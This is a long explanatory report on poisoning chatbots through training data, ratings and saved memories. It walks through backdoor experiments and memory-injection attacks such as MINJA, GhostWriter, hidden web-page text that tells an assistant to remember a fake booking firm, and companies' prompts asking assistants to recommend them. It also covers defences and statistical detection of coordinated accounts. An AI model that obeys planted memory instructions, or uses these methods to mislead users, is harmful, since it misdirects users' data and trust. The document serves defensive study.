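The product is negative if the two examples pull the weights in opposite directions, as they would if $y$ denied that wags exist. If the honest example is about tax law, the product may be close to zero, and a million such examples may barely change what the model has learned about wags. Kloft and Laskov's detector has no unrelated examples of this kind, because every honest point pulls on the same centre.

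A small change to their model illustrates the difference. Suppose that only a fraction $g$ of honest input concerns the attacker's subject and the rest has no effect on it. The attack then stalls at

$$D = \frac{v}{(1-v)\,g}$$

If all honest input is relevant, an attacker who supplies 0.01% of the input stalls at 0.0001 radii. If only one honest conversation in 10,000 is relevant, the attack gets as far as one radius. If none is relevant, it never stalls, and the displacement is the number of hostile points divided by $n$, however many honest conversations there are. That last case gives the pattern Souly and colleagues found, but the comparison is only an analogy, since a chatbot has no single centre and no radius.

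Details of their experiments fit this explanation. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, they matched every poisoned example with one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. To dilute the poison, they added more ordinary, harmless instructions. So the ratio of closely related clean examples to poisoned ones stayed the same, and only the number of loosely related ones grew. Directly opposing examples had a stronger effect. After planting the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers trained the model further on German questions with English answers, and about 100 of these cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

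One result fits this explanation less well. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples for Llama 3.1 at the start of training, 100,000 later examples of ordinary data reduced the backdoor's success to almost nothing. So ordinary data does have some effect, at least when it comes last. They did not run the obvious test, varying how closely the clean data was related to the poison, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

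*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the same idea. In its simplified setup, each training example carries information about only one of many separate quantities, and what the model learns about a quantity depends only on the examples about it. Halder and colleagues spread the poison over all the quantities, so clean data opposes it everywhere and the poison's share of the data matters. If an attacker put all the poison on one quantity, only the clean examples about that quantity would oppose it. However, the researchers kept the quantities separate because that makes the equations solvable, and they didn't offer this structure as a finding about real chatbots.

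Halder and colleagues were interested in general damage. They also trained real language models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase $\Delta$ in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. It followed an approximate power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. They used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, because a model that reads a tiny amount of bad text hardly gets worse overall. An attacker who wants to ruin a chatbot for everyone should therefore expect much more resistance from honest data than one who wants to change its answer to a single question.

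### When clean data strengthens an attack

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that dilution can backfire. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the new copy answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of those that didn't.

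The extra training time did not cause the German answers. When the researchers repeated the poisoned lists alone for the same number of training steps, the model still produced no German. In another test, they kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. German answers were most common, at about 59%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were.

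Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model learns a score for German that is the sum of $a$, for being asked to continue a list, and $b$, for seeing the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so the poisoned data only establishes that $a + b = 1$. The researchers argue that training on these examples alone tends to attribute the German to the task, which makes $b$ small, so Michael's name has little effect when he asks about something else. Clean lists have the task but neither the name nor the German, so adding them forces $a$ close to 0 and $b$ close to 1, and the model attributes the German to the name.

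Clean data can also strengthen attacks that don't rely on hidden signals in numbers. Training on obsolete bird names can make a model write as though it lived in the nineteenth century. After training on 600 such examples, all from a user named "Michael", Qwen3-8B did this in about 8% of its answers to him. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names and other users' names, the rate rose to 72%. Clean data isn't always necessary, though. Another model, Gemma 3, learned to answer in German from a much larger set of poisoned lists alone.

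These results complicate the hypothesis about unrelated data. In the number-list experiments, unrelated instructions weakened the effect, while clean examples of the same kind strengthened it. This may be because the attacks depended on a trigger. Honest examples without the trigger don't contradict a backdoor, and they can help the model learn when the backdoor should apply. When Clarke and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned number lists, the effect disappeared.

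A false claim like the one about wags has no deliberate trigger, and an honest user who gives a correct answer about wags a good rating contradicts it directly. If the attacker's odd prompts act as an accidental trigger, as Hillel and colleagues' results might suggest, clean examples could tie the false claim more closely to those prompts. That would protect ordinary users, who ask in plain words, but none of these studies tested it.

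### Poisoning over several update cycles

Repeated updates give an attacker more opportunities, but how much of the earlier influence carries over depends on how the operator trains. If the operator starts each cycle from the last released weights and trains only on new conversations, the model behaves much like a detector with a fixed memory. It moves a little each cycle, and the next attack starts from where it ended up. If the operator restarts from a clean model each cycle and trains only on recent data, the attacker has to begin again. If the operator restarts from a clean model but reuses all the old data, the old poison stays in the training set, along with the honest data that may oppose it.

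When a chatbot learns from ratings, one successful attack could make the next easier, because the average push per attempt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If one cycle raised $p$ on an ordinary question from 1% to 10%, the same number of attempts in the next cycle would push about nine times as hard. Honest users might also stop counteracting the attack, since someone who believes a confident false answer may give it a thumbs up. Both effects are plausible, but they follow from simple models of training, and an operator's other reward signals might cancel them.

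Rounds of fine-tuning on clean data can weaken an attack. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested backdoors that an attacker plants before a model's release and does not reinforce afterwards. Existing methods lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several clean rounds. A new method designed to last did much better, and training techniques that help a model retain old skills also helped it retain the backdoor.

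In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model survived three more passes of training on a clean dataset only as large as the poisoned one. But Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned backdoor almost disappeared after training on 100,000 clean examples. The studies used different attacks and models as well as different amounts of clean data, so it is hard to say how many rounds of clean training an operator would need to remove an attack.

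None of those tests includes an attacker who returns with new poison. *Layer of Truth* comes closer because it kept training its models on false facts during a long run. After 11,800 training steps, one model still named Marseille as the capital of France, but it had also begun to write like a visitor to a travel forum. An attacker who keeps adding poison may therefore damage the chatbot in ways that its operator notices. However, this was one continuous run, with no honest users responding to successive versions of the model.

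*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examined repeated preference tuning. The researchers gave a model a trait in the first cycle and carried the weights forward. In later cycles, they marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, imitating users who always prefer the newer version. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated, so the title suggests that traits mostly don't grow stronger on their own. However, the researchers introduced the trait only once, whereas an attacker with a working account could add to it in every cycle.

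*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies attacks on successive stages of a model's later training, but such stages, for example fine-tuning followed by preference tuning, usually come before release. To measure the threat to a deployed chatbot, researchers would have to run several update cycles with a small, steady supply of hostile input and simulated honest users who react to each new version. They would also need to repeat the test with each cycle starting from the same clean weights, to see how much of the attacker's progress came from building on earlier cycles. A gradual attacker would send very little in any one cycle, so an operator might have to compare behaviour across many accounts and months to notice the attack.

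## How does a planted memory outlast the conversation?

Once an attacker gets a false entry into a chatbot's memory, the application can put it back into the context within hours, without waiting for the next update cycle.

### The memory cycle

An application gives a chatbot memory in four steps. It extracts something worth keeping from what it has just read, usually by having a language model write a short note. It saves the note outside the model, retrieves the notes that seem relevant when a later question comes in, and places them in the context with the question. Suppose Ada mentions while booking a flight that she doesn't eat meat. The application saves "Ada is vegetarian". When she asks for restaurants in Lisbon a month later, the model reads that note along with her question, just as it would read a false one.

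Applications readily save what users mention in passing. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers had five models write notes after chats about subjects such as organising a garage, during which the user made a passing remark that touched on anxiety or numbers. The notes recorded the remark in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The remark affected later answers less reliably. Only one model's answers clearly changed by more than any earlier chat would have changed them.

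Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four occasions on which agents save something to memory. An agent may save something because someone explicitly asks it to, or because the operator's standing instructions are to keep whatever looks useful. It may also summarise a session that has grown too long or is about to end, or turn a task it has just finished into a procedure for next time. The model decides what goes into memory in all of these cases except the first, where the request determines it.

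To retrieve notes, many applications compare meanings. A separate program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $E(q)$ is the embedding of the question and $E(m)$ that of a note, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(q,m) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(m)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(m)\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same thing and lower for unrelated ones. The application takes the $k$ notes with the highest scores, often between three and five. A single poisoned note therefore reaches the context only if fewer than $k$ other notes score higher for that question.

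### Where a false entry comes in

The attacker's text can arrive in a user's own prompts or in something the assistant reads for the user. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Faizan of the security company Forcepoint, gives an invented example of the second route. A company's travel assistant opens a web page about bad weather. Text near the bottom, hidden from human visitors, names a fake firm as the official provider of emergency bookings and includes an instruction to remember this. The assistant's software extracts all the text, visible or not, and saves the claim. A month later, an employee's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake firm.

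Planting a memory works because a model reads its whole context as one run of text. Dash and colleagues point out that it can't reliably distinguish a user's request from a sentence on a web page that looks like one, or later trace a claim to its source. Once the claim is in memory, it looks like part of the assistant's own knowledge.

What an attacker can achieve also depends on who shares the memory store. If the memory is personal, the attacker has to get the victim's assistant to read their text, as the travel page does. If the store is shared, the attacker can just type to the assistant themselves, because one user's entry can turn up in another user's context. A hospital might use a shared store so that an answer one nurse has worked out can help the next.

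Memories planted through outside material seem more dangerous than those planted through user input. *MemPoison* (2026) compared attacks on ten agents and found that entries from tools or other agents corrupted behaviour more often. Memory stores that kept the incoming text whole were the most vulnerable, while those that split it into separate facts were less so, probably because some of the attacker's wording was lost.

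### Poisoning a shared store with ordinary questions

The best-known attack on a shared store is MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025). It is designed for an attacker who can only ask questions and read the answers. One of its targets was an agent that looks up hospital records. The agent stores past questions with its own reasoning and uses the most similar ones as worked examples for new questions.

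Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. They ask an ordinary question about A and add a claim that A's data has moved to B's file. The agent accepts the claim, writes it into its reasoning and looks up B, and the application saves the whole exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the claim each time until it is gone. Each time, the agent retrieves the earlier exchanges from memory and copies the switch from A to B. Memory eventually holds an ordinary question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a nurse later asks about A, the search retrieves that record because its question is so similar to hers.

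Dong and colleagues tested this attack on the hospital agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning the attacker wanted for 98.2% of the attacker's questions, and the poisoned records then misled them on 76.8% of the victims' questions. (The often-quoted figures of above 95% and above 70% come from the first version of the paper.) Success rates varied widely. Swapping patients worked 57% of the time, and steering GPT-4o to the wrong product worked 98.9% of the time. The agents handled unrelated questions about as well as before, except for a moderate drop for the question-answering agent.

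The attack depends on all users sharing one memory, and Dong and colleagues overstate how common that is among consumer chatbots. They cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting lets OpenAI train on a user's chats. It doesn't put one person's saved notes into another person's context. They also suggest that where memories are separate, an attacker could hijack a victim's account, but that requires much more than asking ordinary questions.

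### Do honest records crowd out the false one?

The hospital agent started with only four honest records, and the other two agents started with none. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues argued that these conditions were idealised, since a working system fills up with legitimate questions. They repeated the patient swap with smaller models and added six honest records, two of them about the victim. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini.

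| Honest records | Poisoned records | Records retrieved | Poison reached the context | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Up to 3 | 100% | 62% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 27% | 7% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 26% | 6% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 38% |

In the bottom row, the memory held only ten records, so the poison was always in the context. The attack still succeeded much less often than it had against an empty memory. So honest records seem both to take up places that the poisoned record would otherwise get and, when they appear beside it, to give the model correct examples to follow.

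The millions of records that a real hospital's system could hold wouldn't necessarily make the attack very hard, although Sunil and colleagues expect them to. Records about other things score low for the victim's question, so they don't displace the poisoned one, however many there are. Similarly, in training, clean data on other subjects may do little to counter what an attacker planted. A patient nobody has asked about yet might therefore have very little protection, while one whom staff look up every day would be well protected.

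Dong and colleagues had tested dilution by raising the number of honest questions from 25 to 100. The success rate of the patient swap fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the shopping site and on a second hospital dataset, where it replaced one drug with another. They think the patient swap became less successful because questions about patients are short and have much the same form whoever the patient is, so records about other patients also competed with the planted ones.

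The two studies also differ in how hard the attacker tried. Dong and colleagues used 15 attack questions for each swap, each in several shortened versions. Sunil and colleagues used two or four prompts, tested a single pair of patients, and retrieved records by counting the letters that differ instead of comparing meanings. Sunil and colleagues' result is good evidence that testing with a nearly empty memory exaggerates the attack's success, but much weaker evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed against a full one.

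### GhostWriter and the personal assistant

An attacker can plant a false memory in a user's personal assistant by sending the user an email. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied assistants that read a user's inbox and calendar and save what they learn. In one of their examples, the attacker writes that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The attacker does this without accessing the user's account or seeing the memory.

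The researchers call the attack GhostWriter. They first gave every assistant a simulated working week of honest emails and meetings, then ran 16 versions of the attack against five memory systems, each with four models. The assistants saved the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

The 98% is high mostly because these systems save nearly everything that comes in. Dash and colleagues attacked two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, through web pages, documents and similar material, and succeeded only about 50% of the time on average. They found that the more readily an agent wrote and consulted its memory, the easier it was to exploit. Torres and colleagues tested each planted memory with a request the attacker had aimed it at, such as emailing the client, so the 60% doesn't measure how likely any given question is to trigger the memory.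 A week of email is also a small store, so the doubt about MINJA applies here too, although a user may well have only one or two notes about a colleague's address.

Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection, text written to pass as an instruction to the model. It flagged 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made courteous requests. A filter trained to detect prompt injection caught none of either kind.

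### Checking entries before trusting them

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, checks an entry when the application is about to save it and again when it retrieves it. They tried three policies for saving. The loosest just asks a language model whether the entry will be useful. The middle one has the model give four scores between 0 and 1, for the entry's usefulness $u$, its reliability $r$, its origin $o$ and its type $t$, and saves the entry only if

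$$0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad t(1-o) < 0.6$$

An instruction has $t = 1$, contact details have $t = 0.1$ and a plain fact has $t = 0$. An untrusted email has $o = 0.2$. If such an email contains an instruction for the assistant to copy an outsider into all correspondence, then $t(1-o) = 0.8$ and the policy rejects the instruction.

For the colleague's new address, however, $t(1-o)$ is only 0.08, and a useful entry with $u = 1$ passes the other test even if its reliability is zero. So the middle policy can't stop this attack, the researchers' own example, as long as the model classes the message as contact details. In the experiments, this policy let most of the attacks through. With GPT-5.4-mini, for example, at least 71% of them got into memory.

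Under the strictest policy, a model judges whether an entry could change what the assistant does and rejects it if the risk is high enough. A second model then checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This policy let in about 15% of the hostile entries with the three more capable models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that handled the long checklist poorly. Adding the check at retrieval brought the attack's overall success rate below 12% for the better models and to 20% for Llama. The assistants' answers got only slightly worse.

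The figures are encouraging for a defence that a developer can add without changing the assistant's memory system. But Torres and colleagues chose the numbers in the formulas by intuition, and their attackers didn't know the defence was there.

Faizan proposes something simpler, a risk score that needs no language model. The application records where each memory came from and adds points for warning signs:

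| Warning sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on" | 30 |
| A contact, supplier or web domain the organisation hasn't met before | 30 |
| A conflict with something already in memory | 40 |
| A sensitive subject, such as payments or security contacts | 20 |

Faizan also counts the source's reputation but gives no point value for it. The scheme sends a high-scoring memory to the user for confirmation, quarantines it, or discards it. The changed email address would score at least 70 points if the colleague's real address was already in memory, so this scheme covers the gap in AM-Sentry's middle policy. A genuine change of address would get the same score, and the user would have to confirm it.

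Faizan reports no test results, and the numbers are only illustrative. The article's demonstration program uses different rules. An unconfirmed memory starts with 25 risk points, gains 25 more for a word such as "booking", and is too risky to use at 50, so the program would not use the note "Ada is booking a trip to Lisbon".

Setting the threshold is a problem for other defences too. Sunil and colleagues built a trust score for the hospital agent. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the defence rejected all 23 entries, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with perfect scores, and 54 of those were poisoned. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag anything risky, it caught most of the attacks on patient records but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions.

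Some developers attach a cryptographic signature to each memory entry so that the application can check which component wrote it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves who wrote an entry but not whether the entry is true. If an assistant accepts a false email as true, its note about the email will still have a valid signature.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

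People outside research have already tried to plant memories, mostly to sell things. In February 2026 Microsoft described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. On some sites the prompt also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The assistant receives the prompt as if the user had typed it. MITRE's catalogue covers the technique under poisoned agent memory.

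Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools that produce such buttons had made the practice easy to copy.

The researchers counted prompts in circulation. They didn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether anyone later got a different recommendation because of it. They say effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. The count could also be too low, since it covers links in emails and would miss a button that nobody had emailed.

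There is some evidence that a memory like this would affect an assistant's answers if the assistant saved it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) audited six models and found that a stored preference for certain news outlets changed which outlets they cited. A memory about houseplants made no detectable difference, so the effect came from the memory's content. However, the researchers placed these preferences in memory themselves, while a company's prompt first has to get past the assistant's defences.

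### How common is hostile use?

Nobody has published a count of malicious memory poisoning attacks. The latest judgement comes from David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (3 November 2026). He said that attackers weren't using the technique broadly yet and that most demonstrations came from researchers, but he expects it to become "a quiet form of persistence".

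Other public reports agree with this. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that demonstrations have worked against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Dash and colleagues mention incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft and Amazon Bedrock, but the reports they cite come from security researchers, and only Microsoft's describes prompts that outsiders were already using.

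Kasabji's view is still one expert's impression, and this kind of attack is easy to miss. It needs no malware or stolen password that security software might detect, and its effect may appear weeks later, as in the delayed attacks that Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes. Someone whose assistant recommends the wrong travel firm has little reason to suspect a web page the assistant read last month.

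### Memory compared with weights

A planted memory can affect the chatbot's next answer, whereas poisoned ratings have no effect until the operator trains on them. But a planted memory usually reaches fewer people, since only a change to the weights reaches everyone who uses the model.

Memory is also much easier to inspect, because it is stored as sentences. A Copilot user can open a list of saved memories in the settings and delete any of them, and most other assistants offer something similar. A claim trained into the weights, like the one about wags, has no entry that a user can read or delete.

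Users can't always spot a planted memory by reading it. "Remember this company as a trusted source" looks odd in a list of memories, but a colleague's false email address looks like any other address, and the user has to think to check the list. Deleting the entry may not be enough, because some systems merge new notes into old ones or link them together, and part of the lie can survive in another note. Dash and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent keeps improving its saved procedures and treats every run without an error as proof that the steps are right, so a hostile step can become more firmly embedded each time the agent uses it.

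A false claim planted in a chatbot's memory can also end up in the model's weights. If the operator trains on users' conversations, the next update may include answers that the poisoned memory has already influenced. Deleting the memory doesn't remove those answers from the logs.

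## Why can every prompt look harmless when the pattern is an attack?

A content filter checks each message for things the operator forbids, such as abuse or text that tries to override the operator's instructions. Neither a question about wags nor a thumbs up contains any of these. An attacker can therefore plant a false claim using only messages that everyone is allowed to send. These messages are an attack because somebody sends many of them to change the system, and that purpose isn't visible in any single message.

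Suppose a filter gives a message $x$ the value $f(x) = 1$ if its content is forbidden and 0 if it isn't. Checking $n$ messages one by one amounts to computing

$$\max\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

which is 0 whenever every message passes, whether there are three messages or three thousand. A stricter filter doesn't solve this, because a filter strict enough to reject questions about an unfamiliar animal would also reject a great many honest ones. To find the attack, the operator has to look at the messages together, including who sent them, when, and which answers the senders rewarded.

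Saved memories have the same problem. *MemPoison* found that checks made when an application saves a record let through records that look harmless but do damage later, either in combination with other records or when a trigger appears. Suppose one note says that bills under £500 don't need approval, and another says that a certain supplier sends its bills in instalments of £450. Both could be ordinary facts about a business, but an assistant that reads them together may pay the supplier £4,500 without anyone approving it.

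According to *MemIncept*, a single record strong enough to change an agent's behaviour often looks malicious, while a harmless-looking one often has little effect. Its attack therefore uses a set of harmless-looking queries that influence the agent together.

### How weak evidence adds up

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker start at 1 to 10,000. The account then sends a kind of message that attackers are 1.3 times as likely to send as ordinary users are, perhaps a question that asks the chatbot to choose between two claims about an obscure subject. By Bayes' rule, the operator multiplies the odds by 1.3, which raises them to about 1 to 7,700, still too low to act on.

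If the account sends more messages of the same kind, and each is independent evidence, the operator multiplies by 1.3 each time. After $n$ messages the odds are

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1.3^{\,n}$$

| Messages | Odds of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 7,700 |
| 10 | 1 to 725 |
| 25 | 1 to 14 |
| 36 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 50 | 50 to 1 |

Fifty messages that each provide almost no evidence of an attack together make one about 98% likely. The odds of an attack grow exponentially with the number of messages, so half as many messages give far less than half the odds.

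The starting odds matter as much as the messages. If only one account in a million belonged to an attacker, the same 50 messages would give odds of about 1 to 2. Operators don't know what share of accounts belong to poisoners, because they have no confirmed cases to estimate it from.

### Messages that point the other way

The calculation also assumes that all 50 messages are of the suspicious kind. Suppose 65% of an attacker's messages are of this kind, compared with 50% of an ordinary user's. Each suspicious message then multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.50 = 1.3. Each other message multiplies them by 0.35/0.50 = 0.7, because ordinary users send a larger share of non-suspicious messages.

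If an account sends 50 messages of each kind, the odds that it is hostile fall to about 1 to 1.1 million. An analyst who looked at only the 50 suspicious messages would conclude that the account was almost certainly hostile. This mistake is easy to make when an investigation starts with a keyword search, which returns only matching messages.

Logarithms show how fast the evidence builds up when the operator counts everything. Each message from this attacker adds, on average,

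$$0.65 \ln 1.3 + 0.35 \ln 0.7 \approx 0.046$$

to the logarithm of the odds. Getting from 1 to 10,000 to even odds requires an increase of $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, or about 200 messages. That may be too slow. In the dilution test by Hillel and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones were enough to change a small model's multiple-choice answers.

An attacker who suspects that the operator is counting can add ordinary messages as cover. With these numbers, three ordinary messages cancel the evidence from four suspicious ones. The attacker then has to send nearly twice as many messages, and some of the ordinary ones may dilute the poison if the operator trains on them.

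### Linking the accounts

A careful attacker would spread the 50 messages across several accounts. If each message comes from a different account, the operator sees 50 accounts, each with odds of 1 to 7,700, and none stands out. The evidence adds up only if the operator can tell that the accounts belong together. If the operator links only 25 of the 50, the odds are 1 to 14 instead of 50 to 1.

Five kinds of signal can help, and none of them appears in a single message. Each also has innocent causes.

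| Signal | What the operator compares | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The number of messages on a subject with the usual number | A news report |
| Shared infrastructure | Network addresses, devices and payment cards across accounts | A university whose students all share one network address |
| Near-duplicate wording | The text of messages from different accounts | A prompt that people copy from social media |
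| Concentrated ratings | How much of the rating on a claim comes from accounts that rate little else | A small company's staff checking answers about their employer |
| New accounts acting alike | What recently opened accounts do first | A school class trying the chatbot for the first time |

To judge whether a burst of questions is suspicious, an operator needs to know how often one would occur by chance. If people ask about a subject independently, twice a day on average, the number of questions per day follows a Poisson distribution, and ten or more would arrive on only about one day in 21,500. But an operator watching a million such subjects would see about 46 bursts of that size every day by chance. A burst is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it is a reason to look at other signals.

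To compare wording, software can break each message into short runs of words and measure how many runs two messages share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs, a common measure is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for messages with identical sets and 0 for those with nothing in common. "The wag is a real animal" and "the wag is a real mammal" share four of the six different word pairs that occur in them, so they score about 0.67. An attacker can lower this score by having a language model reword each message. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that memory systems use to compare meanings, would still place the reworded messages close together. They would also do this for honest messages on the same subject.

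Ratings are harder to disguise, because the attacker has to reward the chosen claim for the attack to work. If $s_j$ is the share of an account's ratings that concern subject $j$, the operator can measure their concentration with

$$H = \sum_j s_j^2$$

An account that rates only wags scores 1, and one that splits its ratings equally among ten subjects scores 0.1. An attacker who gives 100 ratings on wags would also have to rate about 216 other answers, each on a different subject, to bring the score down to about 0.1.

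An obscure subject therefore has a disadvantage for the attacker. Honest users aren't rating the false claim down, as they would on a popular subject, but they also aren't adding ratings that would hide the attacker's. If all 200 thumbs up for a claim about wags come from four accounts, an operator that groups its ratings by claim can notice this without reading any conversations. An operator that only counts each account's total ratings could miss it.

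These signals are not independent evidence. Suppose a teacher asks 30 pupils to open accounts and see whether they can get a chatbot to say that an imaginary animal exists. The accounts are new, share a network address, and send similar questions within the same hour. The pupils may also give a thumbs up to the funniest false answers. One lesson has produced all five signals, so multiplying the odds for each would count the same lesson five times.

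### When a crowd behaves like an attacker

The 50 messages in the original calculation were independent, but messages from real people often have a common cause. A rough way to allow for this is a formula from survey statistics. If the average correlation between messages is $\rho$, then $n$ messages carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 messages are worth about 8.5, and the odds of an attack rise only to about 1 to 1,100. Even an unlimited number of messages would be worth no more than 10, which would leave the odds at about 1 to 725.

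The correlation formula gives the amount by which to discount the evidence but doesn't account for what else might have produced it. The operator also has to consider a genuine crowd, as a third possibility besides a coordinated attack and unrelated users. If such crowds are 20 times as common as attacks, the starting odds of attack, crowd and unrelated users might be 1 to 20 to 10,000. If the crowd sends the suspicious kind of message as often as the attacker does, 50 such messages rule out unrelated users almost completely. But they multiply the odds of an attack and of a crowd by the same amount, so the chance of an attack is just under 5% and would stay below 5% after a thousand more.

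To tell an attack from a crowd of ordinary users, the operator needs evidence that is more common in one than the other. After a news event, there will be a news report, and many of the people asking about the event will have used their accounts for other things for months. They will disagree about what happened, ask different follow-up questions, and lose interest after a few days. Accounts that an attacker set up for one purpose are less likely to have a history of other use, although a patient attacker can build one.

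These tests work less well for fans and protesters. A singer's fans may all praise the same album in the same words, and campaigners may ask their supporters to give a thumbs down to answers they consider biased. Both groups coordinate openly, and their members are separate people who mean what they say. Their ratings can still push the model in one direction, as an attacker's can. Whether this counts as poisoning depends on what the operator wants to learn from users, which can't be determined statistically. The operator can exclude a group's ratings from training without accusing anyone in it.

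Microsoft (2026) investigated summary buttons that open a visitor's own assistant with a company's promotional prompt already filled in. The assistant's operator sees many unrelated accounts sending nearly the same text. Comparing the wording would correctly reveal a campaign, but the accounts belong to its targets, so banning them would punish the victims without affecting the company.

Microsoft gave examples of such links for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. If a campaign is spread over five assistants, each operator's logs contain only part of it. The pattern may therefore be clearer to someone who sees the links, as Microsoft did in email traffic, than to any operator.

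### Attacks that unfold in one agent's memory

An attacker can also spread a pattern over time within a single account. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The Regina researcher's article, which Stuff republished from The Conversation, compares the agent's memory to an employee's notebook. Somebody slips in a line saying that requests from a certain person "have already been approved". The employee does several unrelated jobs normally, then looks at the notebook when that person makes a request.

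The researchers tested four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Evaluations that looked only at individual steps could miss the slow-drift and backdoor attacks until their effects appeared in later interactions. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked worrying, then less worrying, before the attack developed fully, which the researchers call a non-monotonic pattern. A security team that saw a suspicious message and then watched the agent behave normally for a while could therefore close the case too early.

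This is good evidence that a clean result at one step doesn't mean an attack has failed. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) notes that it doesn't show how common such attacks are, because the researchers constructed the attacks themselves. The report says the study appeared in the journal IEEE Access. A collection of attacks also can't show how often a check on whole sequences would falsely flag an honest user. The study concerned what agents save to memory, so it doesn't measure attacks spread over many accounts or carried out through training.

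The same news report describes a separate demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An Amazon Bedrock agent read hostile text from an outside source. The text altered the agent's summary of the session, and the summary carried the text's instruction into later sessions. A tester who examined only that first session would have had to recognise the danger in the summary before it had done any harm.

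*MemoryDojo* (2026) is a benchmark for following such poison from session to session. After the session in which the attacker's text arrives, a language model checks what the agent has saved. The benchmark then tracks persistence and propagation separately. It uses "persistence" in a narrower sense, to mean that the originally poisoned entries are still in memory and the agent still retrieves them. Propagation means that later sessions create new poisoned entries or rewrite clean ones to include the poison, so deleting the original entry stops only persistence.

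Another approach is to measure what each memory does, whatever it looks like. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to estimate how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in the agent's behaviour. The obvious method is to leave out one memory at a time and run the task again. If $D(M)$ measures how far the agent strays from its proper behaviour with the set of memories $M$, the contribution of memory $m_i$ is

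$$\Delta_i = D(M) - D(M \setminus \{m_i\})$$

Testing five memories this way means running the whole task five more times, which is a lot while a user is waiting. The method can also give the wrong answer when memories work together. If two notes contain the same false claim, removing either one changes nothing, so both look harmless. In the example of the £450 bills, removing either note stops the payment, so the method assigns equal responsibility to both, although one may be a genuine company rule. Testing every pair as well would add ten more runs.

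### False alarms from honest behaviour

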